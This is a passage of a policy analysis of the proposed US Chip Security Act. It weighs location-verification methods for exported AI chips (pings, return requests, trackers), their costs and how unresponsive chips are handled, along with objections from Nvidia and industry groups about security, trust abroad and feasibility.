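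**Random return requests.** BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Suppose the owner of 1,000 chips in Malaysia has secretly sent 200 to China. If BIS asks for ten, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If only 50 were sent, the chance falls to about 40 percent.

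Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, while CSET's researchers found that "mail-in inspections" fell short on security. CSET's caution seems justified. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler might bring a few chips back before the deadline. Embassy staff would also have to recognise replicas and chips marked with another chip's serial number. Large, sudden requests would work better than requests for one chip at a time, but they would disrupt honest owners more and require more storage space at the embassy.

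Pings don't work while chips are in transit. US authorities have covered part of this gap by hiding location trackers in server shipments they thought likely to end up in China, as SiliconANGLE reported in *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), citing Reuters. The trackers help build cases against smugglers. American investigators have used the technique on other controlled goods for decades, according to Techzine's *US authorities trace AI servers with hidden trackers*. But investigators must suspect the right shipment beforehand, and a smuggler who finds the tracker can remove it. Trackers therefore suit investigators but would be a poor way for thousands of honest exporters to prove compliance.

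### Costs, and who runs the servers

CSET recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up on the leads it produces. Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Tavenner reports that inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on a single price assumption, but it does depend on how accurately the model represents smugglers' tactics.

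CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns of "significant shortcomings" that it thinks have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles at best. CSET expects the system to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter.

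IAPS's estimates make the technology look cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The landmark figure assumes 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, according to Transformer. The top of that range would buy only 500 H100s at $25,000 a chip. However, IAPS's summary gives a cost of under $1 million to set up and maintain an entire software-only scheme for several years. That is hard to reconcile with the landmark budget, since even 40 servers at $25,000 would cost $1 million a year, so the higher figures are safer for planning.

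Much of the gap between "cheap" and "non-trivial" probably comes from what each estimate includes. The IAPS figures cover firmware and landmarks. CSET's system also needs reporting servers, an outside operator, someone to track every chip's intended location through each resale, and inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Staff cost more than the pings used to locate chips, and more alarms require more staff.

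The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write the rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate lists no overseas inspections. It also doesn't count exporters' spending on the mechanisms as a cost imposed by the Act, because nobody is entitled to an export licence.

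Resale also makes chips harder to track. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and Nvidia is generally not liable for what a reseller does unless Nvidia knows of a planned diversion. If each seller had to report only on its own customer, a chip could go untracked after the third sale. CSET proposes making a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is elsewhere. That entity could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party.

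CSET would have a separate company, certified by BIS, run the landmark and reporting servers. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD run the landmarks. Their arrangement would be quicker to set up, as Nvidia already has location software that works with its own servers. But a chip maker that reports a customer may lose that customer, so CSET's arrangement is better for a permanent system. In the meantime, CSET suggests letting companies use any method that meets its four criteria. After a trial period, BIS could choose one method or keep allowing any that qualifies. The Act would permit this, since it would let BIS set different requirements for different regions and companies.

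### When a chip does not answer

A missed reply is weak evidence of smuggling, because the chip may have failed or the owner may have switched it off. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a data centre with 1,000 chips would lose four or five a year to ordinary faults. If 200 chips stopped replying in one week, faults alone would be an unlikely explanation.

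BIS should first have a second landmark try to contact the chip and give the owner a short, fixed period to explain or repair the fault. An owner who says the chip is broken should be able to produce it. A return request would be most useful in this case because it wouldn't take a working chip out of service. A dead chip can't sign a message, so staff would have to examine it closely for signs that it had been swapped for another.

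If the owner cannot produce the chip, or many chips stop responding at the same time, BIS should send inspectors at short notice to test the remaining machines while they are switched on. Avellar and Grunewald would also use video checks to follow up anomalies, which makes sense for small anomalies. BIS should pause new licences for the owner and the reseller while it investigates. If it confirms a diversion, it can impose civil penalties itself, even on foreign companies, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department and often an extradition.

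Ten extra employees could not investigate every unresponsive chip worldwide this way. BIS would do better to compare the number of unresponsive chips at each site with the number expected from normal failures, and send inspectors only where the two differ greatly.

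## Objections from Nvidia and others, and the replies

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and the software lets auditors from BIS check each chip's identity and location. Bloomberg called Nvidia's wider compliance overhaul a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before Congress the day after the announcement.

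The older objections still matter, because the Chip Security Act would write the checks into law and apply them to far more owners.

### Security

Nvidia set out its security case in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely. David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote the post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

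Reber mainly argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Engineers normally layer several safeguards so that one flaw cannot bring down a whole system. Anyone who learned to operate a kill switch could disable every chip that had one, and Nvidia's chips run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres. Reber does not object to optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature.

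The post doesn't discuss checking where chips are, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* describes the post as opposing tracking too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, argues directly against tracking in an essay on the 2025 version of the bill. It says that American agencies and allied governments use the same chips that Nvidia exports. An attacker who found a flaw in the location feature might use it to locate or disable chips in military or other critical systems, and old chips would keep the flaw for years.

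Nvidia and the Center both cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while leaving the government a way to read them. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption and shut the government out. The Center's essay wrongly describes the flaw he found as one that let outsiders use the government's access. Clipper is therefore better evidence that owners might evade a compulsory control than that hackers might exploit one.

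A ping avoids most of these dangers because the landmark server can't use it to read the chip's data or stop the chip from working. The bill's sponsors have also dropped the study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, which had alarmed the Center most. The June 2026 text says that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, hardware changes or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside a set area).

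But that wording doesn't forbid such features, and the Commerce Secretary could still require enhancements later. Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, with a check before they could connect, Newsroom America reports. He had a similar idea before the 2025 bill, when Reuters reported that his plan would also stop unlicensed chips from booting up. Nvidia's warning about kill switches applies much more to that idea than to the present Act.

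Some risk remains even with a bare ping:

- **The key.** The location program needs access to the chip's secret key. Cloud customers may rely on signatures from the same key to confirm that their data is on a genuine chip. If a bug let an intruder obtain signatures at will, those customers could no longer trust that check.
- **The network.** The owner has to open the data centre's firewall to the landmarks.
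- **The register.** Whoever keeps the list of chips and their locations holds a map of valuable targets.

These risks resemble those of other remote monitoring software. CAIS Action Fund points out that chips already send out a lot of data about temperature and power use. Nvidia could also limit the risks by leaving the location program out of firmware for chips sold in the United States, since the Act covers only exports. At least one large operator seems to think that tracking helps its security. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its own AI chips across all its data centres to protect against theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

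### Trust and sales abroad

At the end of July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia responded in August with its blog post against backdoors and kill switches, published in English and Chinese.

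The Chip Security Act was then a bill less than three months old, and no law required tracking. If a proposal was enough to prompt a summons, a law could give Beijing a much stronger reason to steer buyers towards Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. The Center also expects buyers outside China who worry about privacy and control of their data to look for other suppliers, including Chinese ones. It offers no sales figures or survey of buyers to support this.

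The summons also weakens the argument that rejecting the Act would protect Nvidia's reputation in China, since the regulator accused the company even though Congress had not passed the Act. Nvidia currently sells neither the H200 nor its Blackwell chips there, so tracking could harm little legal trade for now. How buyers in countries such as Malaysia would respond to tracking matters more.

Their position changed in November 2026, when BIS issued new rules on remote access. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. A buyer in Kuala Lumpur may therefore have to choose between a tracked American chip and no American chip, which supports the claim that verification could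 open markets. The buyer could still turn to Huawei, but Huawei would have the same chance to sell whenever BIS refused a licence.

Martin interviewed one seller who faces this choice, Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia. If promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help get chips approved, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it." He also complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and worried about "vilifying an entire region". He is only one reseller, but his comments suggest that sellers may mind the delay more than the tracking.

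Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips when Nvidia announced the new requirement. That is some evidence that owners will accept location software, but it isn't strong:

- The total is smaller than the number of processors that Megaspeed alone imported.
- The software is free and also monitors whether chips are working properly, so many owners may have installed it for that reason.
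- Some may have had little choice. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

Sales to neoclouds over the next year should provide better evidence, although it will be hard to separate the effect of compulsory tracking from that of the new licences. The supporters' case would be much stronger if BIS promised to approve exports of verified chips faster, but the Act does not require this.

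### Feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also argued that the technology must be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect. CAIS Action Fund calls that a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it.

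It is fair to call the system as a whole "untested". The ping has worked in small trials, but nobody has used it to police hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might want to cheat. Calling the system "infeasible" is harder to defend. Before the 2025 bill, Foster told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop".

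Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, said in an interview published by *MIT Technology Review* on 12 November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that they could implement the Act's measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster's account is weak evidence by itself. He co-sponsors the bill and says Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story.

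Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence, because the company has deployed a method related to the one its trade association doubted. When it announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. A year later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had developed and deployed the software "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", as Mollman reports. The tool judges location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

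But until now Fleet Intelligence has mostly had to work for owners who wanted it. While the software was optional, a smuggler could leave it out, and a missing report meant little because the owner might never have installed it. Once Nvidia requires it, a missing report becomes a reason to investigate, and someone has to do that work. Nvidia says it will continue its own checks at customer sites.

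Nvidia's new requirement also has gaps. The announcement gave no start date and left unclear whether customers must add the software to older equipment, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026). The requirement applies to neoclouds, so a shell company that buys servers from a reseller and never claims to rent them out might escape it. Nvidia can also change its policy when political pressure eases. But the Act would cover exports to all kinds of buyers, and an exporter who ignored it would break the law.

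The Center worries that tracking would need extra components, use more power and slow down AI work. This could be true of new hardware, but it is hardly true of a ping. If a chip signs 20 messages an hour and each signature takes a millisecond, signing uses 20 of the 3.6 million milliseconds in an hour, or less than a thousandth of 1 percent of the chip's time.

A House Rules Committee text from August 2025 responded to the feasibility objection by limiting the mandate to technology that was "feasible and appropriate" when the Act became law. The June 2026 text gives exporters more flexibility by letting BIS accept audits or company statements instead of pings. The SIA's doubts are a good reason for BIS to run a trial before making pings compulsory, but a much weaker reason to reject a bill that doesn't require them.

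The people who call the technology ready also have a stake in the outcome. Firms that sell tracking technology endorsed the bill in June 2026, and a mandate would bring them customers. Foster may see location checks as a step towards operating licences. On the other side, Nvidia and other SIA members would have to do much of the work and could lose sales whenever a check exposed a customer. Published error rates from an independent trial would be more useful than assurances from either side.

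### What a location leaves out

Even a perfect location check does not show who is using a chip. In the Center's example, a ping to a server in Singapore would look the same whether the server belonged to Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model.

A register that linked each chip to its licensed owner would help with the shell company if someone checked who was behind it, but it wouldn't reveal a Chinese customer who rents from an honest owner. Supporters can reasonably reply that location checks are meant to catch smuggling, and that controlling rentals is a separate job. Nvidia now accepts both. It says it is applying the new remote access rules worldwide and supports legislation to give them a firmer legal basis.

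A more basic disagreement is over whether China's access to these chips needs limiting. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether Nvidia had accurately described the risk of Chinese military use in its export licence applications. Huang defended the company's argument that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology. CAIS Action Fund replies that Nvidia's chips have already been found in Chinese military systems. If Huang is right, catching smugglers provides much less protection than the Act's sponsors believe.

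Location verification cannot settle that argument, and its value depends on US export policy. If the US government let Nvidia sell its best chips freely in China, nobody would need to smuggle them there. Nvidia says it has "confidence in Congress", working with the administration, to decide which chips may go to countries of concern and how many.

A partial opening would be different, because BIS would need a way to check where the chips were. Most of the H200s that ByteDance and Tencent were allowed to buy, for example, had to stay outside mainland China. A ping from a nearby landmark server could confirm this for chips in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur.
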